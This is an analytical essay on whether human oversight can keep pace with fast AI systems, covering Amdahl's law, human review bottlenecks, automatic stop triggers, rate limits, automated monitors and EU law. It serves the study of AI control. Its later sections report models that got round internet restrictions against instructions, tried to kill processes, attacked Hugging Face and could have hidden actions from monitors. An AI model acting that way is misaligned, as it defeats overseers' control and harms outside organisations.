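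Critics found the ratio of ten million easiest to attack. One reader pointed out that a brain-like system running that fast would produce far too much heat, but thought a hundredfold speed-up was plausible and left most of the argument intact. *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a similar defence, that chips ten million times faster than the brain would still be 100 times ahead if they used their parts 100,000 times less effectively. The arithmetic is right, but the penalty of 100,000 is a guess. For the language model examined earlier, the chip was about seven million times faster than a neuron and the penalty was about 500,000, which left the model about 14 times as fast as a person speaking.

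People can look almost frozen at a speed ratio far below ten million. They do in the film, and another reader worked out from the camera's frame rate that it slows them down only about 26 times.

A more serious objection is that Critch's systems act ten million times faster as well as think faster. A military drone may have to wait for a person to approve an attack, and if an AI takes over that decision, the drone still has to fly to the target. Flying 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, because a moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed, and the drone isn't built to withstand that speed.

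The same critic argued that speed is of little use without information, which an AI would have to gather at the world's pace. In reply, another participant imagined a war in which one side has only four days a year to think and act, but has a perfectly secure room for its discussions. The room would hardly make up for the lost time. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks secrecy cancels a hundredfold speed advantage, but the slower side also acts more slowly, so the example doesn't answer the point about drones.

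Critics also asked for an example of an attack that an AI could carry out because of its extra speed and that people could not. The main suggestion was to talk with thousands of people in parallel. This avoids waiting for any one slow person, but it depends more on the number of copies than on speed. Critch concedes that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger, which fits this exchange better than his image of people as plants.

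### Sensing, signalling and acting

Sandberg explains why a very fast mind would find the physical world dim and sluggish. A sensor that takes more readings per second gets less light or sound in each one:

signal per reading = signal per second ÷ readings per second

A faster camera collects no more light in total, so an AI using one would have to wait for many pictures and combine them to see as clearly as it could with one picture from a slower camera. Suppose one point on the camera's sensor receives a million particles of light a second. At 100 pictures a second, each picture gets about 10,000 of them, and random variation is about 1%. At 100,000 pictures a second, each gets about ten, and the variation is over 30%.

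Signals also take time to travel. In optical fibre they move at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.19 seconds. An AI at r = 10 would experience this as a two-second delay. At r = 1,000 the delay would be over three minutes, and at Critch's ten million it would be 22 days.

When a processor sends a command to a machine, the number of clock ticks before a response comes back is at least:

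ticks spent waiting = 2 × distance × ticks per second ÷ signal speed

Sandberg's printed formula divides by the tick rate instead of multiplying by it. This must be a slip, because a faster processor gets through more ticks during the same wait. For a robot arm one metre long and a processor with two billion ticks a second, the signal's journey takes only about 19 ticks. Most of the delay comes from moving the arm. If that takes half a second, the processor waits a billion ticks, and a mind at r = 1,000 has the equivalent of more than eight minutes to think about something else. Small machines generally respond faster than large ones.

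Beyond a certain point, extra speed may add little. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to inflate the bag. The crash sets this deadline, and deciding before there is anything to detect would not help. Electronics could already meet it in the early 1970s, and faster chips have since mostly let the unit make a more sophisticated decision.

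Sandberg concludes that fast computing helps small systems with strong signals more than large systems with weak, uncertain signals. By that standard, a building site is close to the worst environment for a fast AI, and a computer network is close to the best, because its signals are clear and the parts the AI acts on are tiny switches.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that using more processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes about 1,000 steps on one processor. With enough processors, each can add one pair at the same time, then they can add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about ten rounds. More processors can't reduce this further, because each round depends on the results of the one before.

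The same reasoning applies to a plan that mixes thinking with waiting. Let f be the fraction of the plan's duration, at human speed, that a faster mind can't shorten. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ r)

Suppose a plan takes a person 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and ten waiting for deliveries, so f is 10%. At r = 1,000, the thinking takes a little over two hours, but the waiting still takes ten days. The plan is finished about 9.9 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast mind could finish it only ten times as fast.

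The values of f below are rough illustrations, since nobody has measured them across whole fields:

| Activity | What has to wait | Assumed f | Speed-up at r = 10 | Speed-up at r = 1,000 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer trading | Exchanges and networks | 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Writing software | Tests and other programs | 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| Persuading one person in a chat | The listener | 33% | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
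| Laboratory science | Cells, animals and instruments | 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Construction | Materials, machines and workers | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The assumption for software may be optimistic, since the copies of Claude that ported Bun spent a lot of time waiting for other programs. The figure for persuasion comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which the debaters took about 95 seconds over each reply. Six replies would therefore fill nine and a half minutes of a typical 14-minute conversation, and the listener would take up the rest. If the conversation were by email, f would be close to 100%.

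Forecasts about construction have a poor record. An interviewer for the magazine Persuasion (2026) recalled someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there within 18 months. California's housing shortage was no better nine years later.

Amdahl's law assumes that a faster mind follows the same plan as a slower one, but the faster mind may find a plan with fewer slow steps. Suppose a scientist needs ten experiments in a row, each lasting a month. An AI with years of thinking time between experiments might choose them so well that it needs only three, which would save seven months that the formula treats as fixed. The AI could also run several experiments at once, if it had enough equipment and none of them depended on the results of the others.

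Planning can only partly replace trying things out. If each step of a 20-step plan has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan has only a 36% chance. More thought may improve those odds, but for many steps the only way to find out whether they work is to try them.

The AI also keeps thinking while it waits. During the ten days of deliveries in the example, a mind at r = 1,000 has 27 years of thinking time. Overseers gain ten days to notice the plan and cancel the order, which helps only if they know which order to cancel.

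### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

Amodei took a similar view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed asking how much additional intelligence helps with a task when other things are also in short supply, such as data or the time cells and animals need to grow. He thought laws and people's reluctance to change their habits would slow progress too. He expected these limits to constrain AI tightly at first, but expected AI to find ways around many of them later.

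Amodei still predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. For an AI that thinks 100 times faster than people, this would mean an f of about 9%, much lower than the 50% assumed for laboratory science above. But his prediction also depends on large numbers of AI systems and better experimental methods, not just on thinking speed.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, focuses on danger. *A Country of Geniuses* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, summarises it as saying that powerful AI would be like a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Amdahl's law might also reconcile the two speeds Amodei gives in one sentence of the essay, though he may not have had it in mind. If 10% of the work did not speed up, systems that thought hundreds of times faster than people would get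 about ten times as much done.

His two essays are compatible because benefits and harms can have different values of f. A new medicine has to be tested in people, but stealing data with AI requires no such testing.

### Do people set the speed limit?

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Kapoor think that human institutions are the main brake. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use the products well. Narayanan's World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology* lists something that slows each stage:

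| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | A capable model may not be a reliable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and so does making sure that uses are safe |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

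A product also needs feedback from real use to become reliable. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades. Developers could let the cars drive in harder conditions only after they had proved safe enough in easier ones.

Narayanan argues that use lags behind access, citing a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter, he and Kapoor add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the models' release. The products behind both figures have changed a great deal since.

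The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users of AI determine how quickly it matters, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a system for predicting sepsis, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how much the AI changed what doctors did.

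The AI Futures Project is most interested in how AI companies, governments and the military use AI. AI companies know how to use their own systems and face little regulation, so they can put a new model to work on AI research as soon as it exists. Even if hospitals and factories took decades to adopt AI, the companies might by then have built far more capable systems, which could help remove the obstacles to adoption.

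On self-driving cars, the reply points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It concludes that the apparent speed limit comes from poor data efficiency, meaning that the systems learn too little from each example, and that AI need not stay less efficient than people. This is a good answer to the claim that learning must take decades, but some delays don't depend on data efficiency. A drug's side effect that appears after five years takes five years to observe, even for someone who needs to see it only once.

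Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also doubt that most tasks resemble chess, where heavy computation gives a decisive speed advantage. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment counts somewhat against the prediction about persuasion, since the AI raised three times as much extra money as professional canvassers. But the sums were under £1, and giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests.

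### The first harm or the last job

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan found that they were partly answering different questions. Narayanan was asking how long AI would take to spread through the whole economy, which depends on the slowest adopters, while Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. She noted that regulation and customers' preferences hold back harmful uses much less than helpful ones.

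Cotra's question seems more important for control. Overseers need to know the smallest f among the plans that could do serious harm, and that number could be close to zero even if the average across the economy were reassuring. Software is the obvious place to look for such plans. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2016, programs attacked and defended computer systems without human help, and the defences had to work in seconds instead of days or weeks.

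Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine looking inside AI companies and finding AI systems leading teams, handling purchases and moving large sums with little human review. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. In the guide, he and Kapoor also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly.

Some critics now accept part of the case that AI is a normal technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* responds to one who agrees that the economic effects so far look like those of a normal technology, but worries that AI could quickly become dangerous in fields such as hacking and biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show they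 will continue to.

### Why the slow parts may shrink

Some of the waiting in f is for natural processes, and some is for people to review and approve things. Critch's readers noticed that removing these human steps gives an advantage, whether to an AI that works around people or to a company that delegates more decisions to its AI.

Amdahl's law shows why that advantage grows with r. Suppose that five of the ten days of waiting in the 100-day plan are for human approval and five are for deliveries. At human speed, dropping the approvals shortens the plan by 5%, which is hardly worth the risk. At r = 1,000, the whole plan takes just over ten days, and dropping the approvals halves that. Making the AI ten times faster still would save only about two hours, so its owner would gain far more by removing people than by speeding it up further.

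Sandberg notes that in some markets, whoever reacts first takes most of the profit, so it can be worth paying a lot for speed. Cotra describes how this could lead to chief executives who are in charge on paper but have to let AI make every decision, because all their competitors do. Narayanan agrees that companies are heading towards something like this, but he compares it to their dependence on the internet and expects it to take decades. He doesn't regard it as a safety risk in itself.

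The institutions that might stop companies from removing people from the process are slow too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress could force governments to settle major questions much faster than their procedures allow, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Slow institutions protect people only when an AI needs their permission to act, as it would with a new drug.

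Concrete will still take more than an hour to harden, even under competitive pressure, so some of f will remain. But an approval step will stay in place only as long as people are willing to accept the delay or the law requires them to.

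## Can oversight be made faster, or the machine slower?

Companies can speed up oversight by automating it, and they can slow a machine down by limiting what it does or by pausing it. People can't approve every action once thousands of AI agents are at work. But the alternatives all have drawbacks. Automatic stops catch only problems somebody anticipated, automated overseers have to be trustworthy, and delays cost money that a competitor may not be spending.

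### Human approval of each step

The simplest safeguard is to make an agent wait until a person has approved its next action. The agent can then act only as fast as the person reads, however fast it thinks. If each check takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can approve 960 actions in an eight-hour day.

One agent can produce more than that. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that the company's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each averaged about 1,075 decisions a day, or one every 80 seconds.

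| Time per check | Checks per reviewer in eight hours | Reviewers needed each day for a billion decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,880 | 11,200 |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 33,600 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 336,000 |

At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the 30-second checks would cost about $4.9 billion a year. Reading everything the agents write would take many more people. An agent writing 41 tokens a second, the average for OpenAI's agents, produces about 2.7 million words a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in eight hours, so each agent would need 22 readers.

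Waiting for approval also slows the agent. One that takes 80 seconds to make each decision and then waits 30 seconds for approval gets 27% less done. If it became ten times faster, it would spend eight seconds on each decision and still wait 30, so waiting would take up nearly four fifths of its time.

Anthropic's staff see only a tiny part of what its agents do. According to Mint, an automated monitor screens every action before it happens, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August. A separate system examines transcripts of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so people examine about one in every one to two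 million.

With only 50 cases, one person working a 40-hour week could spend 48 minutes on each. That is enough time to understand something complicated, while 30 seconds usually is not.

### What happened to code review at one company

Programming offers good evidence of what happens when output grows faster than people can check it, because software companies record who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted code changes per engineer.

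By April 2026, the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months were proposing an average of 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI may not explain all of the increase. When He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase.

The number of changes proposed at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company moved much of the reviewing to software.

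| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes had tripled, so people were still reviewing about 2.4 times as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown roughly ninefold.

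Despite this, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of proposed changes that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, a change they describe as essentially flat. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly.

Neither figure is strong evidence of how well people were reviewing. An acceptance rate means less once the checks have become more lenient or automatic. Developers reverse a change only after somebody has found a fault in it, so the reversal rate misses security holes that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The results would look the same if AI reviewers were as good as people, if people had never caught many faults, or if nobody had found the faults yet.

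The study provides even less evidence about rare, serious harm. It covered 196,212 proposed changes, so if one in 100,000 had contained something disastrous, there would have been about two, far too few to noticeably affect the reversal rate.

Human review didn't get faster, either. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer than others to go from a person's first review to acceptance, after adjusting for size, and drew about 9% more human comments. This suggests that reviewers were still paying attention to some of them.

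Studies of other projects have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made to open-source software with AI were closed without an explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of the five agents studied received more comments than human changes did, even though projects accepted them faster.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes that did, but weighting the results by contributor removed this difference. For "fleet operators", a group with much stronger signs of automation, the review rate was below 30%. But it was only about 50% before coding agents came into use,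 and it fell only to about 40% in projects that stayed active throughout, so automation can't fully explain their low review rate.

Anthropic has the same bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits how fast the company can work, and that Anthropic calls this a case of Amdahl's law.

### Choosing the trigger for an automatic stop

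An automatic stop, like the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, takes people out of the response altogether. It works only if its designers choose the right trigger. Sandberg argues that the trigger has to be both necessary and sufficient for a stop. Necessary means that harm never happens without the trigger, so the stop misses nothing, and sufficient means that the trigger occurs only when something is wrong, so there are no false alarms.

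Few real triggers meet both conditions. A rule that halts any agent sending more than 1,000 emails an hour would halt one sending a newsletter, but not one that revealed a password in a single email. Sandberg adds that a trigger can measure the wrong thing. Stock exchanges sensibly watch prices and trading volume, but those may not reveal a change in how prices move together, which can be a sign that the whole system is in trouble.

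A trigger that stops the machine for only some dangers can be worse than it looks, because people who trust it to protect them have less reason to watch for the others.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real danger is rare. Suppose 100 out of a billion decisions a month are dangerous. A trigger that caught 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stopped one safe decision in 1,000 would stop 99 dangerous decisions and about a million safe ones. Staff would face about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. They could make the trigger less sensitive, but it would then probably miss more dangerous decisions. The 21,000 decisions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in August are few enough to tolerate, but the figure doesn't show how many were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through.

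Making the trigger react sooner doesn't solve this. As Sandberg points out, a decision made before the information arrives can't be certain. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war of 40 years before. Trading programs mistook the old news for new, and checking it would have taken too long to be worthwhile for a trader competing on speed.

When there is no time to think carefully, people can still carry out decisions they made in advance. That is the idea behind OpenAI's rule, described earlier, of pausing any worrying activity that staff can't quickly show to be a false alarm. Staff no longer have to understand a problem before they can stop it, but they will sometimes stop harmless work, and stopping can do damage too. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

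### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time, whether or not anything seems wrong. It needs no trigger, so it can contain a problem that nobody foresaw. The cap follows from the response delay:

highest safe rate = harm people can tolerate ÷ response delay

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute during the 45 minutes its staff took to respond. To keep the total loss to $2 million over that time, a limit would have had to hold losses to about $44,000 a minute. A limit that strict might have made Knight's ordinary business impossible, so a faster response would have been worth a great deal to the company.

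If overseers could tolerate 50 bad emails from an AI agent and needed two hours and 48 minutes to respond, they would have to limit it to 18 emails an hour. If 10,000 copies of the agent each had that limit, together they could send 180,000 an hour, so the copies would have to share a single limit.

A limit on actions also doesn't limit thinking. At r = 1,000, an agent allowed 18 emails an hour has about 56 hours of thinking time for each one. And a limit doesn't protect against an act that does all its harm at once, such as publishing a secret.

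### Automated overseers

An AI overseer can read as fast as another AI writes, so it can close the cybernetic gap described earlier. Anthropic's monitor already screens far more actions than people could, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking at a company studied by He and colleagues.

Whether using a fast AI to oversee another AI makes people safer depends on how far they can trust the overseer. A fast but unreliable overseer will approve harmful actions as quickly as harmless ones. It may also have the same blind spots as the system it watches, especially if both come from the same company or share weights. If two overseers each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both. If their mistakes are identical, one in 100 gets past both, the same as with a single overseer.

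Still, people are much better suited to testing an overseer than to watching every action. They can test it before it starts work, and spend weeks on recorded cases whose correct answers they know. The overseer's speed doesn't matter during the test, but the test's value depends on whether the recorded cases resemble those the overseer will meet later, and whether it behaves the same way then.

People also need to keep checking it afterwards, which takes a lot of reading. If an overseer wrongly passes one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including one of its mistakes. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 3,000 transcripts. At 48 minutes each, one person would need about 2,400 hours to read them, which is more than a year of full-time work.

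The 50 cases a week that reach Anthropic's staff are the ones its system ranks highest, so they should contain far more real problems than a random sample would. But they won't include problems that the system consistently ranks low. To find those, people would have to read some of the low-ranked transcripts too.

Automated oversight uses computing power, too. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and 12% of its computing for research that AI carried out, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Both figures cover all kinds of safety work, so monitoring alone presumably uses less. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because if work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

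### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the exercise's instructions were to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted its results to the website. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

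OpenAI's existing safeguards checked one action at a time. This can fail over a long job because each step may look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something nobody would have approved. The company withdrew the model from internal use, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence seems likely to cross a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false.

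To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The company says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all minor. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because OpenAI judged its own results and gave no numbers.

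The monitor's first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less without weakening the protection. This is the same problem of choosing a trigger that Sandberg raises. A monitor that looks at sequences of actions also has to wait for enough steps to show a pattern, so it may raise the alarm later than a check on single actions would.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test with fewer safeguards. A company can slow one use of its models while another runs without the same protection.

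### Later pauses

A pause gives people time that the paused system can't use. If staff need three weeks to understand a fault, a system that is switched off for those weeks does no thinking in them, however fast it normally thinks. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and any delay before the pause still gives the system time to think.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training of its most capable models resumed on 1 October, less than a month later. During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company had not known about, and the company fixed them.

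On 22 October, the day before the story came out, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it relies on, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The episode is a good argument for letting outsiders test automated overseers.

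Many people in the industry also want a slower pace of AI development, which is different from slower thinking. Clark describes a statement by about 1,300 employees of AI companies asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's data ended in late October, too soon to tell whether his call had any effect, and its staff disagreed about some of the conclusions.

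### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it is going wrong, and ignore or overrule its output. They must also have a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state.

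These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them. They are now due to begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used, but it does not mention speed. It sets no maximum response time, no minimum time for a reviewer to consider a decision, and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. A regulator could reasonably argue that a stop button is ineffective if the harm is done before anyone can press it. Nobody will know whether courts agree until the duties apply.

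The article also tells companies to help overseers guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Approving half of all code changes without comment may be a sign of this bias, or it may mean the changes were fine.

One rule in Article 14 does impose a human pace in practice. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. A faster system could suggest more matches, but it wouldn't speed up their confirmation.

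Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the agents in this summer's incidents anyway, because the Act largely exempts research and testing that companies do before they put a system on the market.

### Who pays for slowing down

A company that slows its AI bears most of the cost itself, by losing sales and falling behind competitors, while the benefit of fewer accidents goes largely to other people. As an invented example, suppose a short delay costs a company $5 million and cuts the risk of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. That reduction in risk is worth $10 million to society as a whole. But if the company would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, the reduction is worth $2 million to the company, which then has a financial reason not to delay.

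Liability for the full damage would reverse that calculation, at least for accidents a company could afford to pay for, but it would not remove the pressure from competitors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field. Anthropic proposes that leading developers in several countries agree to slow down together, in a way each can verify.

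Sandberg cites a mathematical model of such a race, in which safety work slows each team down and the teams tend to build unsafe AI. In the model, public information about other teams' progress increases the danger, which is a problem for proposals to make the industry more open. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes measurements that Anthropic wants all developers to publish, including how much of their research AI carries out and how long it takes to review agents' activity. Competitors could use the first to judge how hard they need to race. Review times would reveal much less about a company's progress and are more useful for judging whether it can still control its agents.

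Delay can also reduce safety. Some risks last for as long as people wait, and Sandberg notes that it may then be better to get through a dangerous period quickly. While OpenAI's agents were testing the company's defences during the September pause, they found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Slower agents might have found it later, leaving every system that used the program vulnerable for longer.

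People outside the companies bear the consequences when nobody slows down. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations had no say in how fast OpenAI ran its tests.
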